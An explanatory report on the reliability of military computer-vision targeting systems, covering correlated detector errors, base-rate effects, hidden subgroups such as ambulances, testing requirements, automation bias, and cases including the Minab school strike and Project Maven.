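*Beyond accuracy* (2020) examined sixteen standard networks trained on ImageNet and found that their error consistency was generally very high. It was highest within a family of similar designs, but different families also failed on many of the same images. The paper concludes that combining such networks may help less than hoped. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) found that networks trained with human labels and networks that learned their features from unlabelled images shared errors with each other as much as networks of a single type did.

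People and networks make different mistakes. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022), the consistency of errors on distorted images (κ) averaged 0.36 between people of different age groups and 0.13 between networks and people. Children tended to fail on the same noisy pictures as adults, while networks tended to fail on different ones.

Some newer classifiers make errors that fall between those of ordinary networks and those of people. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested image generators used as classifiers. On pictures with conflicting clues, the ordinary networks made errors similar to one another's, while the generators' errors were closer to people's. Across 17 sets of images, the generator Imagen had the most human-like errors of any model tested, though people's errors still matched one another's considerably more closely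 than Imagen's did.

All four studies used pictures of everyday objects, and none tested vehicles in infrared or radar images. Shared training data is a plausible reason for shared errors, and military developers may have even less varied data. So many studies rely on MSTAR that two suppliers may well have trained their networks on the same few vehicles on the same grass.

### When a second model or sensor helps

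The arithmetic for missed frames also applies to two detectors that examine the same tank:

chance that both miss = chance that one misses × chance that the other then misses too

If each misses 10% of tanks and the misses are independent, both miss 1%. If the second detector fails on 80% of the tanks that the first one misses, both miss 8%, and the second detector has recovered only two tanks in a hundred. For two equally good detectors, κ gives the same result:

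chance that both miss = m² + κ × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the miss rate of each detector. When m is 10%, a κ of 0.67 means that both detectors miss the same 7% of tanks. A κ of 0.13, the figure for networks and people on distorted images, would mean that both miss about 2%.

Errors also depend on whether the system reports a target when either of the two detectors finds it or only when both do. In this example, each detector misses 10% of targets and has a false-positive rate of 5%. "Shared" means that when one detector makes an error, the other repeats it 80% of the time.

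| Rule | Errors | Targets missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | | 10% | 5% |
| Either is enough | Independent | 1% | 9.75% |
| Either is enough | Shared | 8% | 6% |
| Both must agree | Independent | 19% | 0.25% |
| Both must agree | Shared | 12% | 4% |

Two detectors can be combined by requiring both to report a target, which reduces false positives, or by accepting a report from either, which reduces misses. If their errors are independent, each rule nearly eliminates one kind of error but makes the other almost twice as common. If their errors are shared, neither rule changes the error rates much. An operator who wrongly assumes independence would take agreement between the detectors as very strong evidence of a target, when requiring agreement has only reduced the false-positive rate from 5% to 4%.

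A second model is most useful when its developers train it on the first model's known weakness, as one team in the bird-tracking contest did with power poles.

Theodoridis and colleagues offer a simple way to check in advance what a second detector would add. They sort the real objects into those that both detectors find, those that only one finds and those that neither finds. Suppose detector A finds 90 of 100 tanks and detector B finds 85. The two might overlap in very different ways:

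| | Both find | Only A finds | Only B finds | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar errors | 84 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Different errors | 76 | 14 | 9 | 1 |

The separate scores are 90 and 85 in both rows, but adding B recovers one tank in the first row and nine in the second. When Theodoridis and colleagues compared two current detectors on COCO, the one that found fewer objects overall still found some that the other missed.

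Two networks share errors when they work from the same picture, and using a different sensor for one of them can reduce that overlap. How much it helps depends on why the first sensor missed the target. Suppose a camera misses ten tanks: four because it is dark, three because they are behind a barn, and three because their type was absent from the training data. An infrared camera might find the four in the dark, but the barn blocks infrared too, and the unfamiliar tanks may also be missing from the infrared training images. That would leave six misses, whereas independent errors would leave only one.

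Radar has different weaknesses from a camera. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that SAR works in nearly all weather and light, so it can fill in for a camera at night or under cloud. But its images can contain speckle, a grainy pattern caused by the way the echoes combine, and layover, in which the top of a tall object appears shifted towards the radar. In a city, the displaced image of a building can cover a vehicle in the street. Every vehicle detector that Panev and colleagues tested was also weak in cities, so a camera and a radar may well fail in the same streets, although they would complement each other well over a foggy plain.

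Tests on road scenes show limited gains from a second sensor. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2015), in *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection*, gave a detector thermal images along with colour ones and reported a 15% reduction in average miss rate. They aligned the two images with a beam splitter, but images from two separate cameras on a drone may not line up. The detector also predates most of the neural networks described here, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about current systems.

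Bad weather often damages one sensor's data and leaves another's intact, and a fixed rule for combining the two can let the bad data spoil the good. In *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2020) combined cameras, lidar and radar on a car. Their network relies more on the sensors whose data contains more information at that moment. They trained it only on clear-weather data and tested it in fog and snow. The method handles fog on a lens better than deception, because a decoy or a deceptive pattern can give a sensor plenty of clear but false information.

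## Why a high average accuracy can hide dangerous errors

An accuracy figure is an average over every vehicle in a test, so it depends mainly on the common ones. Targets are usually rare, and so are some of the vehicles an army most needs to avoid attacking, such as ambulances. A system can do badly on both and still have a high average accuracy.

Take 10,000 vehicles on the roads of one region, of which 100 are targets. A system finds 95 of the targets and wrongly reports 1% of the other 9,900 vehicles, which makes 99 false positives. (These are invented numbers.)

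### Rare targets and wrong reports

The system is right about 95 targets and 9,801 other vehicles, so its accuracy is 99%. Yet 99 of its 194 reports are wrong.

In a quieter region, only 10 of 10,000 vehicles are targets. At the same error rates, the system finds nine or ten of them and wrongly reports about 100 other vehicles. About nine in ten of its reports are wrong, even though its accuracy is still 99%.

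Both results follow from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a reported vehicle really is a target. It uses the base rate, the share of examined vehicles that are targets:

probability = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

With 100 targets: (0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 49%

With 10 targets: (0.001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 9%

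Accuracy combines the same quantities differently:

accuracy = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false-positive rate)

Overall accuracy is an average of 95% (the detection rate) and 99% (the share of harmless vehicles that the system correctly ignores). The result is always between those two figures, however rare the targets are.

A better detection rate would hardly help, because even if the system found all 100 targets in the first region, only half of its reports would be right. For 90% of reports to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%, or to about 0.01% in the quieter region.

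Users rarely know the base rate before a search. They can estimate it from the number of reports only if they know the false-positive rate precisely. A region with no targets would also produce 194 reports if the false-positive rate there were 1.94% instead of 1%.

### Sixty ambulances

The 99 false positives may also fall very unevenly:

| Vehicles | Number | Wrongly reported | False-positive rate |
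|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulances | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Other non-targets | 9,800 | 39 | 0.4% |
| All non-targets | 9,900 | 99 | 1% |

Nearly a third of the system's reports are now ambulances. The overall rate barely reflects this because ambulances make up only about 1% of the non-targets. Even if their own rate rose from 0 to 100%, the overall rate would rise by only about one percentage point. If the test data label each vehicle only as "target" or "not a target", nobody can draw up this table.

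Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) documented the same problem in X-rays in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Hidden stratification means that a class contains unlabelled subgroups, so good results on the large ones can mask bad results on a small one.

One study examined a network that looks for collapsed lungs, using a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it, was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube used to treat a collapsed lung. The area under the curve was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall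 figure was respectable even though the network did worst on untreated patients, whose lives are in danger.

Another network found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones. The gap was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because the test set contained only 38 subtle fractures, which gives the 90.0% figure a margin of error of about 10 points.

A network can perform poorly even on a common subgroup. On a collection of bone X-rays, one network scored 0.98 on images with surgical implants, which were only 11% of the abnormal cases, but 0.76 on degenerative joint disease, which was far more common. The signs of that disease are subtle, and only 60% of these cases were originally labeled abnormal.

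Testers can list possible weak subgroups in advance and label them in the test set, but they will find only the ones they thought of. An expert can search the errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did, but may still overlook a rare group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method, grouping images by the network's internal features and looking for groups with many errors. On the chest X-rays, 84% of the images in a low-error group showed drains, compared with 17% in a high-error group. On the bone X-rays, the method barely separated the subgroups.

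*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests one reason such grouping can fail. Training tends to make a network discard differences that seem irrelevant to its task. If its features no longer distinguish ambulances from other vans, sorting vehicles by those features won't separate the ambulances. Sorting by recorded attributes instead can't reveal errors caused by something nobody recorded, such as a small change in how a sensor processes its images.

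Hidden subgroups also complicate comparisons between software and people. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a targeting system that is 98% accurate on a set of scenarios where a trained person scores 88%. They ask whether an operator under fire can trust the machine to be better in the situation at hand. It may well not be. For example, out of 1,000 scenarios, the system might get 979 of 980 clear ones right but only 1 of 20 in thick dust, while the person gets 865 of the clear ones and 15 of the dusty ones right. In thick dust, the person would then be right 75% of the time and the system 5%.

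### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all images, so a rare subgroup has little influence. Suppose a network's average penalty is 2 on the 100 ambulances and 0.05 on the other 9,800 non-targets. An adjustment that halved the penalty on ambulances but raised it to 0.07 on the rest would increase the overall average from 0.070 to 0.079, so ordinary training would avoid it.

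*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studied group DRO, a method that minimises the average penalty of whichever group has the highest. It would favour the adjustment, which lowers the largest group penalty from 2 to 1.

They tested it on two sets of images. Waterbirds shows birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the network has to tell blond hair from dark, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. The table gives accuracy on new images in per cent:

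| Training method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 97.4 | 76.9 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Ordinary, strong limit on weights | 95.7 | 21.3 | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| Group DRO, strong limit on weights | 96.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| Group DRO, training stopped early | 93.2 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |

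With the usual settings, group DRO did not improve accuracy on the worst group in CelebA. The network could already label almost every training image correctly, including those of the rare groups, so the method had almost no training error left to reduce. The errors appeared only on new images. Group DRO worked well once the researchers stopped the network from fitting the training images perfectly, either by penalising large weights much more heavily or by ending training early. Average accuracy was then 0.7 to 4.1 points lower than with ordinary training. On a language task, ending training early also helped, but the heavier penalty on large weights did not.

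According to later publications, group DRO depends on conditions that military data may not meet. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that group DRO can fail if one group has many incorrect labels. The penalty for that group stays high, so training concentrates on it and the network may memorise the incorrect labels. The joint-disease X-rays would be a risky case because their labels are unreliable.

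The method also requires someone to assign every training image to a group. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), newer methods need fewer of these labels. Some give extra weight to difficult examples, and others retrain only the network's last layer. But they typically still rely on developers knowing the groups or being able to approximate them, and the information needed to do this is often missing. Training for the worst group is therefore a promising way to reduce errors on ambulances once someone has noticed the problem and collected enough labelled pictures of them, but it is much less useful against a weakness that nobody has discovered.

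### The threshold that does the least harm

Accuracy counts a missed missile launcher and a wrongly reported ambulance as one error each. To compare harm instead, an army has to give each kind of error a cost. Here is the system at four thresholds, with 95 targets found and 99 false positives at the medium one:

| Threshold | Targets missed | False positives | Total errors | Cost if a miss counts 10 and a false positive 1 | Cost if a false positive counts 10 and a miss 1 |
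|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 60 | 1 | 61 | 601 | **70** |
| High | 30 | 10 | **40** | 310 | 130 |
| Medium | 5 | 99 | 104 | **149** | 995 |
| Low | 1 | 500 | 501 | 510 | 5,001 |

The high threshold gives the fewest errors, but it is not the best choice under either set of unequal costs.

The same reasoning works for a single vehicle. If the probability that it is a target is p, reporting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive. Ignoring it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Reporting is the cheaper choice when:

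p > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

If a false positive and a miss are equally bad, the system should report a vehicle when its estimated probability is above 50%. If a false positive is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 91%, and if a miss is ten times as bad, it falls to 9%. These thresholds work only if the probabilities are well calibrated and reflect the local base rate.

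Some false positives also do more harm than others. If a miss counts as 1 unit of harm, a wrongly reported ambulance as 100 and any other false positive as 10, the total harm at the medium threshold is 5 + 60 × 100 + 39 × 10, or 6,395. Another system might also miss 5 targets and make 99 false positives, but with only one ambulance among them, for a total of 1,085. The two systems have the same accuracy, detection rate and precision, yet by these weights the first does almost six times as much harm as the second.

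People disagree for good reasons about how to weigh these errors. No accepted unit exists for comparing a launcher that escapes with the patients in an ambulance. The errors also harm different people, since a missed launcher may kill the user's own soldiers, while a false positive may kill civilians who had no say in the choice. The law of war also protects medical vehicles, so an army can't simply offset an attack on one against launchers it found elsewhere.

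The harm from an error also depends on whether an analyst checks the system's output or a weapon acts on it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes an expected move towards systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't provide them.

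Sightline Intelligence, which sells recognition software, says mission requirements should determine the threshold, according to Unmanned Systems Technology. That is sensible, but somebody still has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false positive. Every threshold implies a range for that ratio, even if nobody states it. Going from the high threshold to the medium one finds 25 more targets and adds 89 false positives, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 3.6 times as bad as a false positive. Not going on to the low threshold makes sense only if a miss is no more than about 100 times as bad. An army could at least publish that range so that others can dispute it.

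### How many trials a rare failure requires

Imagine that the developers retrain the system and want to show that it now wrongly reports fewer than 1 in 1,000 ambulances. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers commonly accept a 5% chance of being misled. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately:

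p = 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the developers therefore need to test 3,000 ambulances without a wrong report. Testing the 100 ambulances in the example without a wrong report would show only that the rate is below about 3%. With one wrong report, the developers would need about 4,700 ambulances, and with two, about 6,300.

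Since only one vehicle in a hundred is an ambulance, the testers would have to film about 300,000 vehicles in ordinary traffic to get 3,000 ambulances. Seeking out ambulances would be much more efficient.

Other protected or easily confused vehicles need their own trials. If 20 subgroups each had a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be a 64% chance that at least one got through 3,000 trials without a failure. Lowering that chance to 5% requires about 6,000 failure-free trials per subgroup.

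Extra video frames can't substitute for these numbers, because errors cluster in time and 3,000 frames may all show one ambulance. If failures come in runs of five frames on average, 3,000 frames without an error show only that fewer than about 1 frame in 1,000 starts a run, so as many as 5 in 1,000 could still be failures. The problem is worse if failures depend on the vehicle, for example on its markings. Then 3,000 frames of 30 ambulances are closer to 30 trials, and a result with no errors shows only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

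Strictly speaking, the count also restarts whenever developers retrain the network, because the new version may fail on vehicles that the old one got right. Earlier results still help developers decide what to test first.

### What official guidance asks for

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main US rules for testing such systems under realistic conditions. Testers must keep an independent set of data that the developers never receive and that shares no examples with the training data. This data must represent real operations, include conditions unlike those in training, and become more comprehensive over time. Test strategies must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and a plan for monitoring the system. Testers must also evaluate the consequences of possible errors.

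Precision would expose the 99 wrong reports in the example, but only if targets are as rare in the test as in the field. If half of the test vehicles were targets, the same error rates would give a precision of 99%. It also isn't enough to make sure that the training and test sets share no images, since new pictures of the same vehicles on the same grass would meet that condition.

The manual's list of measures doesn't include an error rate for the worst subgroup, so a programme could follow it and still overlook the ambulances. However, test strategies must include a "model card", a short document that the manual defines as giving results under a variety of relevant conditions. A careful programme could report on ambulances there. The manual also sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials. This is understandable in rules for many kinds of system, but each programme has to choose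 and defend its own figures.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can alter the output. Frequent changes to a system also make it harder to generalise from any one test. The guidebook recommends involving testers early, using mathematical methods to supplement physical trials, and writing requirements that a test can check. A test could check "fewer than 1 in 1,000 ambulances reported as targets", but not "high accuracy". Later that year, the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covered systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

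Good technical scores don't guarantee good results in operations, as the think tank CNAS (2025) points out. It advises programme offices to work out their measures with testers and operators from early on.

The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their system's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and a sample of ten is too small to represent the rest.

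The rules for autonomous weapons may also be changing. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but no revised text seems to be public. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter that month how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing.

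MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that two leaders of a Pentagon programme for autonomous systems wrote in October that the programme would choose which systems to expand based on their performance in competitions, exercises and combat. Such trials can reveal problems that laboratory tests would miss, but a system that completes 50 exercise runs without an error could still have a failure rate of about 6%. Combat provides more cases, but often no reliable record of what each vehicle was or how many targets the system failed to report.

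## Human checking and the record of use in war

Most current systems leave the final decision to a person, so a false positive normally leads to an attack only if that person accepts it. The protection this gives depends on how many of the software's errors the person notices.

The system that examined 10,000 vehicles reported 194 of them as targets, 95 rightly and 99 wrongly. A careful checker might reject 80% of the wrong reports and 10% of the right ones, leaving about 86 targets and 20 harmless vehicles and raising precision from 49% to 81%. A more trusting checker might reject only 30% of the wrong reports and 2% of the right ones, leaving about 93 targets and 69 harmless vehicles, for a precision of 57%. These rejection rates are invented. Neither checker would recover the five targets the system missed, because no box on the screen marks them.

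### Experiments on people who check machines

Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries, who were asked to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Some participants received a suggestion, supposedly from a human analyst or from an AI, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could leave operators with just enough knowledge to trust AI too much. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a trained analyst would defer to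 a machine.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, classified one from memory and decided whether to fire on it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, even though the researchers had warned them that the advice could be wrong.

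Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a machine's wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. The inexperienced ones chose correctly 80% and 20% of the time.

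People can also rely too much on a machine to alert them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor simulated flight instruments. Students without an automated aid missed 3% of certain events, while students with the aid missed 41% of the same events when it failed to report them. Boxes on a drone's video could have the same effect if analysts treat everything outside a box as empty ground.

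Targets outside the boxes are also rare, which makes them harder for people to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage:

| Share of pictures with a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. Some of their misses may come from pressing the wrong key, since the higher miss rate for rare targets largely disappeared when Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their last answer. But professionals also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 known cancers to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, and the radiologists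 missed 30% of them. When radiologists reviewed the same cases in a session where half the X-rays showed cancer, they missed 12%.

In the example with 10,000 vehicles, someone who searches the 9,806 unreported ones has five targets to find, or about one in 2,000. Targets are far rarer here than in any of Wolfe's tests. Improving the software could create a similar problem for the person who checks its reports. Once 99% of the reports are right, wrong reports are rare, and the checker may catch a smaller share of them.

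*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that a person and an AI system together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Together they still did better than people working alone. Losses were typical of tasks in which people made a decision, as a targeting analyst does.

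Two of the experiments show how much depends on the person. In one, people recognised birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with help from an AI that was 73% accurate. In the other, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with help from an AI that was also 73% accurate, so the AI would have done better without them. For a yes-or-no label, overruling the software raises accuracy only if more than half of the changes are right. A person who is worse than the software at the task can still improve on its results, but only if they can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

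Newer medical evidence suggests that how work is divided between software and people matters. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 on the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, software scored each breast X-ray for risk and marked suspicious areas on the high-risk images. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. This group had 338 cancers detected, against 262 in the group with ordinary double reading, with 44% fewer readings and about the same rate of false positives. An army could direct its analysts' attention in the same way, but it would find it harder to measure whether the arrangement worked. In the trial, further examinations showed which alarms were real.

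### Tired soldiers and consistent machines

Even a poor system might be an improvement if soldiers make more mistakes. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a machine does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is doubtful. He also argued that it feels no anger or fear and does not ignore information that contradicts what it expected. A classifier also does not tire, so it gives the same answer to the same image in its tenth hour as in its first.

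One of his examples is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Members of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's system had recorded it climbing. Crews also act on a system's errors. In March 2003, the software of an American Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen, according to the British defence ministry's inquiry. In each case the correct information was available in principle, but the crew failed to use it or had too little time to look for it.

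Arkin's argument is about what machines could become. A fair comparison of current systems with soldiers would need both to judge the same targets in the same conditions, and no such public test seems to exist. Even a lower error rate might not reduce the number of errors. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he considers safer than human drivers overall, but adds that automation allows more strikes. If people choose the wrong target in 4% of strikes and a new system halves that to 2%, but the army then carries out 300 strikes a month instead of 100, wrong strikes rise from four a month to six.

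### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. It relays a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former US officials. Drop Site News, which interviewed witnesses, counted at least 156 dead, of whom 120 were children and 26 were teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

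The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the main US targeting database still listed the school as a Guards facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019, US intelligence analysts recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main database.

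The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that officials reviewed the building several times but never updated its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old satellite picture that did not show the school. This doesn't quite fit the other evidence, because a picture from 2019 should have shown the football pitch. Either the picture was older than reported or nobody recognised what was in it. If nobody recognised it, the error of perception was human. No account describes a computer-vision model mistaking the school for a barracks, and the wrong label was already in the file.

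The role of AI is harder to establish because the term covers several things. Officials told Bloomberg that the site was entered into the Maven Smart System under its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. For reasons that are unclear, some staff at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes the software, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its product had caused the error. If the officials are right, people took the absence of a warning as reassurance, which is the kind of over-reliance that Skitka and colleagues measured.

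The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials, blamed human analysts in March, long before Bloomberg's account. Both accounts can be true, because some people let the file go out of date and others then trusted a system that used it. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. That comparison is loose because the reported failures all happened before anyone launched a missile.

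Computer vision might even have helped, since an automated comparison of old and new satellite images would probably have marked the new walls. Albergotti says it is unclear whether anyone requested one. The comparison would also have marked car parks and new roofs at many other sites, so someone would still have needed time to review the results.

Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the school, and the rules did not require one to. Target vetting, a separate check on the underlying intelligence, is also optional, and The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

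The US government had not published an official cause of the Iran school strike by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian regional news item that cites The Atlantic. President Trump at first blamed Iran. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to WBOI. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike. By October the full investigation was nearly complete, but advisers to the defence secretary planned to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said only that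 the investigation was continuing.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission has made the most formal finding so far. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in a strike on the town of Lamerd. The mission said US forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. This judgement about checking would stand whether or not AI was involved.

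### Maven in Somalia and Syria

Project Maven's computer vision reached Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase that US special forces used. In November 2026, the monitoring group Airwars and the news site The Intercept published a joint study comparing civilian harm in the two years before and the two years after Maven's arrival. The study used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia, which the group has tracked since 2007. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

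| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could be chance, because with so few strikes, the difference of about six percentage points has a margin of error of about 11.

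Any of several other changes at about the same time could have increased both the strikes and the deaths without any software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and his administration loosened those rules. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and relied more on private contractors.

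The date Maven arrived is also a poor guide to when people used it. Lawfare reports that the special operators disconnected the first version, so Maven may have played no role for an unknown part of the "after" period. But one of Maven's aims was to find more targets faster, and if it succeeded, one would expect strikes to rise.

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is right, but the comparison would also have had trouble detecting an improvement. If Maven had prevented ten deaths while looser rules caused thirty, the death count would still have risen. According to the study, large conclusions about AI's role are "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

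The published study contains no response from the Pentagon. Palantir's spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but gave no figures for Somalia. Earlier official statements differ greatly from Airwars' counts. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had that year acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The Pulitzer Center (2023) reports that a Pentagon investigation of that strike found the forces had followed standard procedures. On the official figures, the before-and-after comparison would show no civilian casualties before and two after.

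The clearest link between Maven and a particular strike comes from the October 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed near the village of Barisha, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, who lost an arm, told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book.

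If Barakat is telling the truth, the detector correctly reported a vehicle, and the error came afterward, when somebody concluded that a vehicle near the raid was hostile. Vision software that finds what people overlook can save soldiers from an ambush, but it also gives commanders more objects to judge in the same few minutes.

### Drones that follow a target and drones that choose one

In Ukraine, machine vision steers weapons as well as informing people. Until recently, both sides used it at scale only for the last part of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). The operator flies the drone by video link and marks a target, such as a truck. The software stores what the target looks like, finds the best match in each new frame and steers the drone to keep it centred. It can finish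 the attack if jamming or a hill cuts the link.

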